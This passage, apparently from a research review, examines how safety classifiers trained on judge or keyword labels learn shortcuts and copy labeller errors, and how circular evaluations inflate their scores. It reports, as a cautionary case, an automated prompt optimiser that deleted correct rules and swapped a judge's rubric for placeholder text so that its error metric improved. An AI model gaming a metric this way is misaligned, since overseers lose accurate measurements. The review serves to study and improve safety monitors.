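The student learns every labeller error that its features can express and doesn't learn the rest. It also misses any part of the correct labelling that its features can't express, so a more limited student isn't necessarily better.

So the most accurate labeller may not produce the best student. In one of Li and Cai's examples, labellers with the same average squared error of 5 produce students with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on whether the labeller's larger errors fall outside what the student can represent.

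Li and Cai prove that a developer cannot, in general, tell from unlabelled data whether the student has improved on its labeller. Their proof uses two imaginary worlds. In both, each item has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The labeller's score is 2u + z + v. The student can only use u and z, so it learns 2u + z. The true score is ½u + v in world A and −½u − v in world B.

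| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain | −1 | +3 |

In both worlds, the labeller raises its score when v is +1, and the student can't use v. Raising the score is correct in world A, so the labeller does better than the student. In world B, the score should fall when v is +1, so the student does better. The developer should therefore use the labeller directly in world A and the student in world B. But the items and both sets of scores are identical in the two worlds, so any method that relies on these alone will make the wrong choice at least half the time in one of the worlds, even with unlimited data.

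The missing information is a single number. If q is the labeller's score minus the student's, the gain is

|q|² − 2 × (average of f × q)

The developer can calculate the first term without correct labels. In the example, q is v, so the first term is 1. The average of f × q is +1 in world A and −1 in world B, so the gain is −1 in world A and +3 in world B. To estimate the average of f × q, the developer needs correct labels on a random sample of items. The sample can be fairly small if the gain or loss is large, but detecting one half as big takes four times as many labels. The number of labels needed for this decision doesn't grow with the number of features the student uses.

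The exact formulas hold only for squared error and for linear students whose features and training settings don't depend on the labels. Most safety classifiers learn from yes-or-no labels with a different measure of error, and training often changes the whole network, including its features. Li and Cai's experiments also use only synthetic data. But the need for some correct labels also follows from the earlier counting argument for yes-or-no labels, which doesn't assume a linear student.

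The formulas also imply that a large network, which can represent almost any pattern of labels, would learn every systematic error in its labels if it had unlimited data. Burns and colleagues make the same point about their own students. In practice, limited data and short training filter out some errors because they favour patterns that are easy to learn. The student is still likely to pick up an error that is easy to learn, such as flagging every text with a certain word.

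### Which errors to expect a student to correct

The table applies these mechanisms to labelling errors described earlier. The outcomes are predictions that assume a pretrained student with plenty of training data.

| Labeller's error | What the student will probably do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A judge gives different verdicts when it rereads the same text | Correct most of these errors | The right label is usually more common among similar texts |
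| A rule abstains on indirect refusals | Label most of them correctly | Many paraphrase refusals that the rule caught |
| A rule marks indirect refusals as compliance | Correct some at best | Wrong labels may be nearly as common as right ones |
| A rule flags medical articles containing "self-harm" | Correct some, if the data includes similar articles without the term | The rule labels those similar articles correctly |
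| A judge marks most reports of hateful incidents as toxic | Copy the error | Similar reports have the same wrong label |
| A judge flags all financial advice because of its own policy | Copy the policy | The labels are consistent and easy to learn |

Developers can also unintentionally push a student towards copying its labeller. HarmBench probably did this by repeatedly training its classifier on cases where it disagreed with GPT-4. Choosing the version of a student that agrees best with its labeller similarly favours versions that have learned the labeller's errors. Stopping training earlier may help, but Burns and colleagues' results suggest that finding the right point to stop requires some correct labels.

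## How can one tell whether a classifier learned the rule or the harm?

A keyword rule and a person applying the policy give the same label on most items, so a classifier can score well on an ordinary test set by learning either the rule or the policy. To find out which it learned, a tester needs items where they disagree, such as a harmless prompt that contains the keyword. The same is true of any shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is meant to capture.

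### Small probes on unfamiliar prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran several such tests on probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text. They labelled each prompt by its source, so every prompt from collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench counted as malicious, and every prompt from Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions, counted as benign.

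Probes trained on one malicious and one benign collection were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections. Wang and colleagues then tested 14 probes, two for each of seven language models, on collections they hadn't been trained on. Their accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench ranged from 0% to 43% and was below 30% in 23 of the 28 tests. All prompts in those two collections count as malicious, so a probe that classified everything as benign would score 0%. The same probes were right on 79% to 95% of Dolly's benign prompts, which suggests that they classified most unfamiliar prompts as benign.

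To find out what the probes had learned, the team used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence form, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions, and separately tested the probes on harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

| Test | If the probe detects harm | If it relies on surface patterns | Result |
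|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts from new collections | Flags most | Misses those that lack the familiar patterns | Flagged 0% to 43% |
| Harmless rewrites with the same sentence form | Passes most | Flags most | Flagged 63% to 92% |
| Paraphrases of the harmless rewrites | Passes most | Passes most, because the form has changed | Passed 83% to 100% |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words | Passes most | Flags many | Flagged 40% to 80% |

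(The paper is briefly inconsistent about which label is correct for the harmless rewrites, but its paraphrase test only makes sense if it is "benign".)

The second and fourth results are strong evidence of shortcuts. The third is weaker, because a probe that labels anything unfamiliar as benign would also label the paraphrases as benign. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would have helped, because a probe that had learned about harm should still flag them, while one that had learned the sentence form should not.

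An edit can add a cue as well as remove one. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of similar probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed lexical cues. A probe that had only lost its cue would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means they rated the benign prompt as more likely to be malicious in over 90% of benign-malicious pairs, so the edited prompts probably contained a cue that misled the probes.

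When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of each collection. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to make this distinction easier for probes to detect by adding an instruction to classify the prompt before the probe read the activations. This raised average AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about four points. But calling the classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", and they don't claim that their probes detect harm.

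### Baselines that can't see the harm

A simpler check is to train a model that has no access to meaning and see how well it does on the same test. Wang and colleagues used Naive Bayes models, which only count words and short phrases. These were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar collections, and mostly above 95%. The probes could therefore have reached their 98% without understanding harm, though this doesn't prove that they also counted words.

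A baseline like this can get a perfect score, as an audit of a popular fake-news dataset shows. The dataset combines about 21,000 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters with about 23,000 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a classifier on the "subject" field alone. Its F1 was 1.000 because the genuine and fake articles have no subject labels in common.

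Verma deleted the obvious clues (the subject field, the Reuters tag and duplicate articles), and F1 on the text fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. It was still 0.926 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 most informative words. The two groups of articles differ in their overall editorial style, so no short list of words accounts for the score. When Verma tested the classifiers on short political statements from another dataset, their AUROC was 0.54 to 0.57, close to guessing. Those statements are much shorter than news articles, which may explain part of the drop.

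Safety datasets can have the same problem. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that detect instructions an attacker has hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Their baseline used seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text lengths. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, where the harmless examples come from other moments in the attacked conversations.

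They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a conversation without the attack. The baseline's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The ordinary probes had a median AUROC of 0.87 in applications they had trained on, so they had learned something about the attacks themselves. But at the default threshold, they flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins.

A high baseline score suggests a problem with the test set, but further tests are needed to find out what the classifier uses. A low baseline score is only mildly reassuring, because the classifier may rely on a pattern that the baseline can't represent.

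### From probes to fully trained classifiers

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only two collections of prompts, with at most 500 prompts from each, so any difference between the two collections predicted the label. Most safety classifiers train on larger and far more varied datasets, and their training adjusts the whole network.

Training on more varied data does help. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets, holding out each dataset in turn for testing. For one version of Llama, AUROC was 0.996 on familiar datasets and 0.912 on held-out ones. On HarmBench, the probe's accuracy was 43% or 65%, depending on which position in the text it read, compared with 7.5% and 29% for Wang and colleagues' two probes on the same model. But 11 of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, and another classifier could identify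 a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so the probe could still have relied on shortcuts.

Training the whole network doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. Verma also trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on the fake-news articles. It beat the simple word-based classifier on familiar subjects, but on new ones its average precision (a summary of precision across all thresholds) fell from 1.00 to 0.87, while the word-based classifier's fell only to 0.95. Validation on articles from familiar subjects didn't reveal the problem, because DistilBERT's F1 there was 0.9995.

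Current safety classifiers show a milder version of this problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found the words most associated with harmful prompts in the training data of WildGuard and of NVIDIA's NemoGuard, then strung them together at random. Both classifiers generally flagged these meaningless prompts more often when they contained more words. When the team added words associated with harmless prompts to 683 harmful ones, WildGuard missed 20 and NemoGuard missed 135. The classifiers' published recall implies that they had missed about 5 and 40 without the added words, so the words affected NemoGuard much more.

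The shortcut words are also some real evidence of harm. When Tasawong and colleagues reduced the influence of harm-associated words on WildGuard's verdicts, its average precision across six test sets rose from 69% to 75%, but its recall fell from 94% to 86%.

In a larger test, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks. Language models and people checked that the intent stayed the same. Each classifier's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts.

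| Classifier | Indirect versions flagged | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

A classifier that responded only to the underlying request would flag the same share in each column. One that responded only to bluntness should be unable to tell the indirect versions from ordinary prompts, but the four classifiers did so with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.96. They seem to have learned something about harm, but also to be more likely to flag a prompt when its wording is blunt.

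Classifiers can also learn shortcuts from responses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of phrase appeared almost entirely under one label in two training sets. These phrases could change the verdicts of classifiers trained on those sets, and did so far more often than neutral text. Language models trained to resist prompt attacks have a similar weakness. According to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), inserting one token common in attack data raised their refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%.

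So the finding also holds for fully trained classifiers, but it is weaker. Narrow training data is probably a large part of why the probes failed almost completely on new collections.

### Why one classifier fell from 91.0% to 33.8%

Both shortcuts and contamination, where the training data includes the test prompts, can cause a large drop in accuracy on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that its training data may have contained the public prompts. It may instead have learned features of the public prompts, such as blunt wording, that were missing from the new ones, many of which framed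 a request as business or research.

The two sets also contain different shares of harmless prompts, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that passes almost every prompt will therefore be less accurate on the new set, even if it detects harm equally well in both. This seems to explain why Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. The published figures imply that it caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones, so its ability to detect harm may not have declined.

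The mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because by the same calculation the model caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the new ones. Some of the apparent misses may be reasonable, since one of the published examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (kappa 0.89), but other people might well call that question harmless.

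Testing Qwen3Guard on new prompts written in the old, blunt style would help separate the two explanations. It should do worse on these too if it had memorised the public prompts, but well if it had learned to respond to blunt wording. Karne's test comes close, because two of the three versions of each request were newly written. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones, which is hard to explain by memory of exact prompts. But the underlying requests were public, so some familiarity could have helped. Shortcuts look like the more likely main cause, but Young's data aren't enough to confirm this, and Young acknowledges that contamination is unproven.

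### Functional tests and minimal pairs

An average score can hide a failure on one kind of item. Functional test suites group short test items by the ability they require and report a score for each group. *HateCheck* (2021) has separate groups for slurs, negated hateful statements and posts that quote hate to condemn it. A classifier that relies on slurs should do well on the first group but wrongly flag many posts in the last. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests for the opposite error, which is missing hostile posts whose wording complies with platform policies.

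XSTest, which tests for too much caution, has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, according to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026). Wang and colleagues' probes raised false alarms on this suite 40% to 80% of the time. WildGuard's published precision and recall imply only about three false alarms on the 250 safe prompts.

That doesn't prove WildGuard ignores alarming words, because it had trained on similar prompts. On OR-Bench, which also includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, about 60% of WildGuard's flags were false alarms. Tasawong and colleagues found a possible reason. In WildGuard's training data and in XSTest, the harmless prompts contain about twice as many safe-associated words as harm-associated ones. In OR-Bench's harmless prompts, the ratio is reversed.

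Minimal pairs, each made up of a harmful and a harmless item that are otherwise as similar as possible, are a stricter test. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built 450 pairs on matching topics, such as deploying a malicious program and analysing one during an authorised investigation. Probes for five language models had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

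These probes raised few false alarms on XSTest. They had apparently learned to recognise dangerous topics, which is enough to classify a question about how to "kill" a computer program as harmless, but not to tell a harmful request about malware from a harmless one. When Schwarz trained new probes for three of the models directly on the matched pairs, those probes could make the distinction. So the activations contained the information, but the probes trained on the broad data hadn't learned to use it.

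Adding matched examples to the training data can reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and harmless text formatted like an attack, and false alarms on clean twins fell from 80% to 17%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose training set includes, for each category of harm, a harmless counterpart on the same topic with similar vocabulary.

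Adding examples on only one side can create a new shortcut. Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on different data and tested each on indirect requests, using harmful ones that a chatbot had answered:

| Training data | Harmful indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16% |
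| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless prompts and harmless ones from OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% |

In the second row, indirect wording appeared mainly in harmful examples, and the classifier began to treat it as a sign of harm. In the last row, it appeared mainly in harmless examples, and the classifier missed nearly all the harmful indirect requests. Using every wording in both harmful and harmless examples largely avoided both problems.

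### A four-cell test for a keyword-trained classifier

The same idea gives a direct test for a classifier trained on keyword labels. Suppose the rule flags every prompt that contains "phishing". The tester writes many sets of four prompts like these:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With the keyword | Write a phishing email that gets staff to reveal their passwords | Write a notice that helps staff recognise a phishing email |
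| Without the keyword | Write an email posing as the IT desk that gets staff to reveal their passwords | Write a notice that reminds staff to change their passwords |

People decide which prompts are harmful without using the rule. The tester sets the classifier's threshold in advance and records the share of prompts the classifier flags in each cell. The results in the last column below are invented.

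| Cell | Learned only the keyword | Learned only the harm | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the keyword | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Harmful, without it | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Harmless, with the keyword | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Harmless, without it | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The two explanations differ only in the middle rows, but the tester needs all four cells. A classifier that flags 60% of harmful prompts without the keyword has learned nothing useful if it also flags 60% of harmless prompts without it. So the tester compares harmful with harmless prompts while holding the keyword fixed. The gap is 65 percentage points with the keyword (95 − 30) and 57 without it (60 − 3). Both gaps would be zero if the classifier had only copied the rule, so clear gaps in both comparisons show that it learned something beyond the keyword.

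The classifier still relies on the keyword. Adding the keyword raises the flag rate by 35 points for harmful prompts and 27 points for harmless ones.

A classifier that learned more than the keyword might have learned another shortcut. The harmful example prompts ask for an email and the harmless ones ask for a notice, so a classifier could separate them by that word alone. The tester should vary such details across the sets, and run a word-count model trained on the same keyword labels on all four cells. If that model shows similar gaps, the classifier may only have learned which words tend to appear near "phishing".

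A classifier can pass this test and still make more errors than its rule. The keyword rule in the earlier example of 10,000 items missed 40 of the 100 harmful items and wrongly flagged 200 harmless ones, for 240 errors. With the flag rates above, the invented classifier would miss 19 harmful items and wrongly flag 60 of the 200 harmless items that contain the keyword. But it would also flag 3% of the 9,700 harmless items without the keyword, or 291 items, for a total of 370 errors. If it flagged 1% of those items instead, it would make 176 errors, fewer than the rule.

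## How does an evaluation become circular?

An evaluation is circular when its test labels depend on the labeller whose labels trained the classifier, or on a source that makes the same errors. In the four-cell test, for example, people must decide which prompts are harmful without using the keyword rule. If the rule influenced their labels, a classifier that copied the rule would score better than it should. Circularity is easy to notice when one judge labels both the training and the test items, but harder when people label the test items and a judge chose which ones they saw.

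### Why shared errors raise the score

Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share s of the items, the test labels are wrong on a share e, and both are wrong on a share r. By the same counting as for a student and its labeller, its measured error is

s + e − 2r

A classifier's measured error equals its true error plus e − 2r, where e is the share of test labels that are wrong and r is the share of test examples on which the classifier repeats a wrong label. The test therefore overstates the accuracy of a classifier that repeats more than half of the wrong labels, and understates it for one that repeats fewer than half.

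For example, suppose a judge labels 1,000 test items and gets 100 wrong. Two classifiers each make 110 errors, but one of them learned from the judge:

| | Judge's student | Unrelated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's errors repeated | 80 | 20 |
| Errors on correctly labelled items | 30 | 90 |
| True accuracy | 89% | 89% |
| Accuracy on the judge's labels | 95% | 83% |

Random mistakes in the test labels instead lower the score of any classifier that is right more than half the time. A classifier that makes fewer than half as many errors as the judge will also score too low, because it repeats fewer than half of the judge's errors and is marked wrong on the rest.

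### One judge labels everything

GPT-4o labelled HarmFormer's training and test pages in a single pass. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, describe the more complicated case of a safety classifier from the company FutureAGI. They collected public datasets and private company data, found that many of the existing labels came from keyword tags, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose better ones. This changed 20.9% of the text labels, nearly all of them from harmful to harmless. The team checked samples of the changes. The relabelling covered 48,218 texts, the same number as in the training and test sets combined, so Gemini apparently relabelled the test texts too.

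The new labels may well be better than the keyword tags, but they give Protect an advantage. On prompt injection (attempts to override an AI system's instructions), Protect matched 97.2% of the test labels, compared with 88.5% for WildGuard and 85.5% for GPT-4.1. Protect was trained on Gemini's labels for prompt injection, and the other two weren't. Some of its lead may be real, but agreement with Gemini's labels can't show how much.

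Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of the comparison because it had been the teacher. Gemini would have scored close to 100% on labels it had largely written. Researchers in diagnostic medicine call this incorporation bias, which occurs when the result of the test under study forms part of the reference diagnosis. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in 1978. A student's score rises for the same reason, although the reference contains its teacher's verdicts rather than its own. A test like this also can't show that a student is more accurate than its judge, because the judge's labels are correct by definition.

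### A related model labels the test

Using a different model to label the test helps only if the two models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did highly accurate models from different companies.

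When one model's answers were used as the answer key for the others, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The accuracy of a small student that learned from a related model is therefore likely to be overstated.

Changing the type of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two models built to make decisions made many of the same errors as general language models, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels. Hossain and colleagues found that shared errors can also make a result look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only when the researchers treated the judges' errors as independent.

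Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) studied a related bias called preference leakage, in which a judge tends to favour a text-writing student model that learned from the judge itself or from a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, and used the same three models to judge the resulting students against each other.

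The score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 62% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's figure is 12 points higher, which is 24% of the average, so the score is 24%. The table shows the results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
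|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The effect depended on the pair of models, and was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It is probably also smaller for safety classifiers, because much of it came from writing style, which a label of "harmful" or "benign" doesn't have. In a later experiment, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model removed the style from their responses. When the students learned from a model's choices between two responses, which is closer to how a classifier learns, the score was only 5.2%.

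Other work also suggests that familiar text explains much of the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges' preference for their own model family fell by 61% after controlling for the probability each judge assigned to the text. In *CoEval* (2026), dropping judges from the same company as the model under test changed scores by at most 0.016 and changed no rankings. For a classifier, the main concern is inheriting its labeller's mistakes about harm, so the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured are more relevant than preference leakage.

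Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, used one judge to score stories for training and another, from a different model family, to score them for the test. They never used the test judge to tune settings, choose thresholds or decide when to stop training. By the test judge's scores, a small student did substantially better than the larger model it had learned from. The task was ranking children's stories by how well they fit a culture, so the result is weak evidence about safety classifiers. Even with separate judges, a mistake that both make still counts as correct.

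### People see the judge's answer

An evaluation against human labels can also be circular if the labellers saw a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labelled the themes in quotes from community discussions, some with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 and others without. Workers who saw suggestions often accepted them, which changed the overall mix of labels. The models then scored significantly higher against these labels than against those of the unaided workers.

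The workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but weren't faster. They took 66 to 91 seconds per quote, compared with 54 to 72 seconds without suggestions, although they also had to rate the suggestions.

A model's suggestions can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since a suggestion can remind people of something they overlooked. But the higher agreement isn't independent evidence that the model was right, and a student that copies the model's judgement will also score higher against the experts' labels.

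Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls this the "Rubber-Stamp Effect". She also warns that unaided annotators get tired, miss details and change their standards as they work, so hiding the judge's answer doesn't guarantee good labels.

Reviewing only the items where people and the judge disagree also favours the judge, as in the GPT-4-guided audit of WildGuard's test set.

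### Keeping only items on which judges agree

Developers sometimes drop items on which judges disagree, because the labels on those items are unreliable. This tends to raise all scores. *Do Encoders Suffice?*, from PwC, shows how large the effect can be.

Seven judges labelled 563,216 responses from 16 language models. Three of the judges ran on Anthropic's Claude models and two were versions of Llama Guard. Agreement among the judges was low, with a Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, of 0.23. Their majority votes became the training labels for two student models, with 150 million and 400 million parameters.

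The test set had 42,899 responses from four recent models to prompts from two public benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate. The researchers also reported scores on a "high-confidence" subset of items on which the judges largely agreed. When they filtered the training data in a similar way, they kept items flagged by none of the seven judges or by at least five.

| F1 | Full test set | Subset where judges agreed |
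|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge | 0.767 | 0.968 |
| SorryBench judge | 0.706 | 0.982 |
| Claude judge | 0.319 | 0.999 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.289 | 0.964 |
| Smaller student | 0.547 | 0.800 to 0.853 |
| Larger student | 0.449 | 0.851 to 0.900 |

(Each student has two scores on the subset because the researchers trained one version on all the labels and another only on those where the judges agreed.)

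They conclude that noisy labels, not the type of model, are a primary limit on the students' performance. This is plausible, since a majority vote among judges who disagree is often unreliable, and a student trained on such votes may learn little about those items. But if the filter removed hard items, the scores would rise even with every test label correct. Suppose there are no labelling errors, and a student is right on 97% of 600 easy items and 60% of 400 hard ones. Its accuracy is 82.2% on the full set, and removing the hard items raises it to 97%.

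Changing the test items by itself had a large effect on the judges' scores. The Claude judge's F1 rose from 0.319 to 0.999, and noise in the training labels can't explain the rise because the judge wasn't trained on those labels.

Its precision rose from 0.19 to 1.000. All seven judges had a precision of 1.000 on the subset, which the researchers say is "by construction", because they kept only "verified judge-positive examples". If one judge wrongly flagged an item that the others passed, the filter would remove that false alarm. This is a form of incorporation bias, because the judges' votes helped decide which items they were scored on. Two versions of ShieldGemma, which had no vote, had a precision of only about 0.10 on the same subset.

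Comparing the two versions of each student is a better test of whether label noise was the problem. The researchers said in advance that they would consider label noise the bottleneck if filtering the training labels raised both precision and recall. They report this comparison only on the high-confidence subset, where the larger student's recall rose from 0.750 to 0.896 but its precision fell from 0.984 to 0.904. Its AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.993 to 0.984, so it flagged more items but was no better at ranking them. The same happened with the smaller student.

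So the evidence that noise was the main problem is weak. The researchers could separate noise from difficulty by having people carefully relabel a sample of the discarded items, then scoring the students on them.

### What do the gold labels in that study describe?

The meaning of the labels on the full test set is also unclear. The researchers write that they took the labels directly from the two benchmarks and that the labels apply to the prompts, not the responses. If so, a refusal of a harmful prompt would count as harmful, and a judge that correctly judged the refusal harmless would be marked wrong.

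The published scores don't seem to fit this description. The number of harmful items a classifier catches can be calculated from its precision or from its recall, so

share of items that are harmful = precision × share flagged / recall

For the Claude judge, this is 0.190 × 25.1% / 0.994, or 4.8%. The AILuminate judge and the larger student also give 4.8%, and the other classifiers give between 4.3% and 4.8%. This implies that only about 2,000 of the 42,899 items are labelled harmful.

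However, 100 of JailbreakBench's 200 requests are harmful, and AILuminate's 1,200 prompts are designed to draw out hazardous responses. Even if every AILuminate prompt counted as safe, those 100 requests would make up about 7% of the test set.

A rate near 5% would make more sense if the labels described responses, because recent models refuse most harmful requests. This is an inference from the published scores, and the researchers may have an explanation. But if the labels describe responses, some person or model must have judged those responses, and the researchers say they did no extra labelling of them.

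The labels may have come from the seven judges' own majority vote. The judges' recall figures add up to 4.9, so the average item labelled harmful got 4.9 of seven possible "harmful" votes. A majority vote would produce a figure like this, but so could accurate labels from another source. Until the labels' source is known, the students' scores of 0.547 and 0.449 shouldn't be treated as accuracy against human judgements of the responses.

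### The judge chooses which items people label

When harmful items are rare, a developer may have people label mostly the items a judge has flagged. Consider again the keyword rule that flags 260 of 10,000 items. It catches 60 of the 100 harmful ones, so its recall is 60%. Suppose people label all the flagged items but only a tenth of the rest:

| | People call it harmful | People call it benign |
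|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all 260 labelled | 60 | 200 |
| Passed, 974 of 9,740 labelled | 4 | 970 |

The rule's recall calculated from these labels alone is 60 out of 64, or 94%. Its false-positive rate is 200 out of 1,170, or 17%, although the true rate is 2%. Only its precision, 23%, is still correct.

Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. In this example, each labelled item that the rule passed counts as ten, so the 4 harmful items become 40 and the estimated recall returns to 60%. The correction requires that the choice of items to label depended only on the flag or on other recorded information. The result can also be imprecise, since here it relies on just four harmful items. If people label none of the passed items, as in *A Coin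 Flip for Safety*, the correction can't be applied.

The bias also affects the evaluation of a student trained on the rule's labels, because the sample leaves out most of the harmful items that the rule missed. If the student misses them too, its measured recall will be too high. If it has learned to catch them, the evaluation will show little of its main improvement over the rule.

### The gold set guides the tuning

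Even independent human labels become less useful as a test if the developer uses them to make choices. Suppose a team tries 20 judge prompts on 200 human-labelled items, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 90% by luck. The gain will be smaller if the prompts often make the same errors. Choosing a threshold on the test items inflates the score in the same way, though usually by less because there is only one number to adjust.

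HarmBench's test of its classifier wasn't fully independent, because the team had tuned its labelling prompts on the same human-labelled responses.

Automated tuning makes this worse because it can try many more changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise a score. When one reference label was wrong, the optimiser deleted correct compliance rules to match it.

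In another case, the system replaced a judge's whole scoring rubric with placeholder text. The judge's output no longer contained any ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because human ratings were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken prompt.

A gold set can also end up mostly machine-labelled when a model is tuned to match a few human labels and then labels the rest. For a benchmark of code quality, senior engineers rated 15 software directories. Wahi tuned a model to match their ratings and used it to rate the other 39. He acknowledges that most of the benchmark therefore measures agreement with that model rather than directly with people.

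### When is a judge-labelled test good enough?

An AI judge can label hundreds of thousands of test items, enough to measure a classifier's performance on rare kinds of harm. It can also apply a policy too new to have a human-labelled dataset. If the judge's labels closely match people's, a developer can reasonably use them for many purposes.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tried to adapt existing safety classifiers to a deployer's written policy without retraining them. GPT-5-Nano read the policy and labelled 28,130 prompt-response pairs from two datasets. The researchers then trained small probes on each classifier's internal activations to predict when its verdict would differ from GPT-5-Nano's, and reversed the verdicts that were probably wrong.

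They checked the judge's labels against the datasets' existing labels. Kappa was 0.838 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.766 on WildGuardMix, with raw agreement of 91.9% and 93.0%. They also scored the adapted classifiers on both sets of labels. The table shows how much each classifier's agreement changed, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Classifier | Change on the judge's labels | Change on the dataset's labels |
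|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama Guard 3 | +6.2 | +3.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | +13.3 | +10.3 |
| WildGuardMix | Llama Guard 3 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | +1.3 | −2.9 |
| WildGuardMix | Beaver | +3.5 | +3.5 |

All six combinations improved when scored against the judge's labels, but only four improved against the datasets' labels, mostly by less, and two got worse. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that scoring against the judge's labels isn't an even comparison of the two versions, because the probes had been trained on those labels and the original classifiers hadn't.

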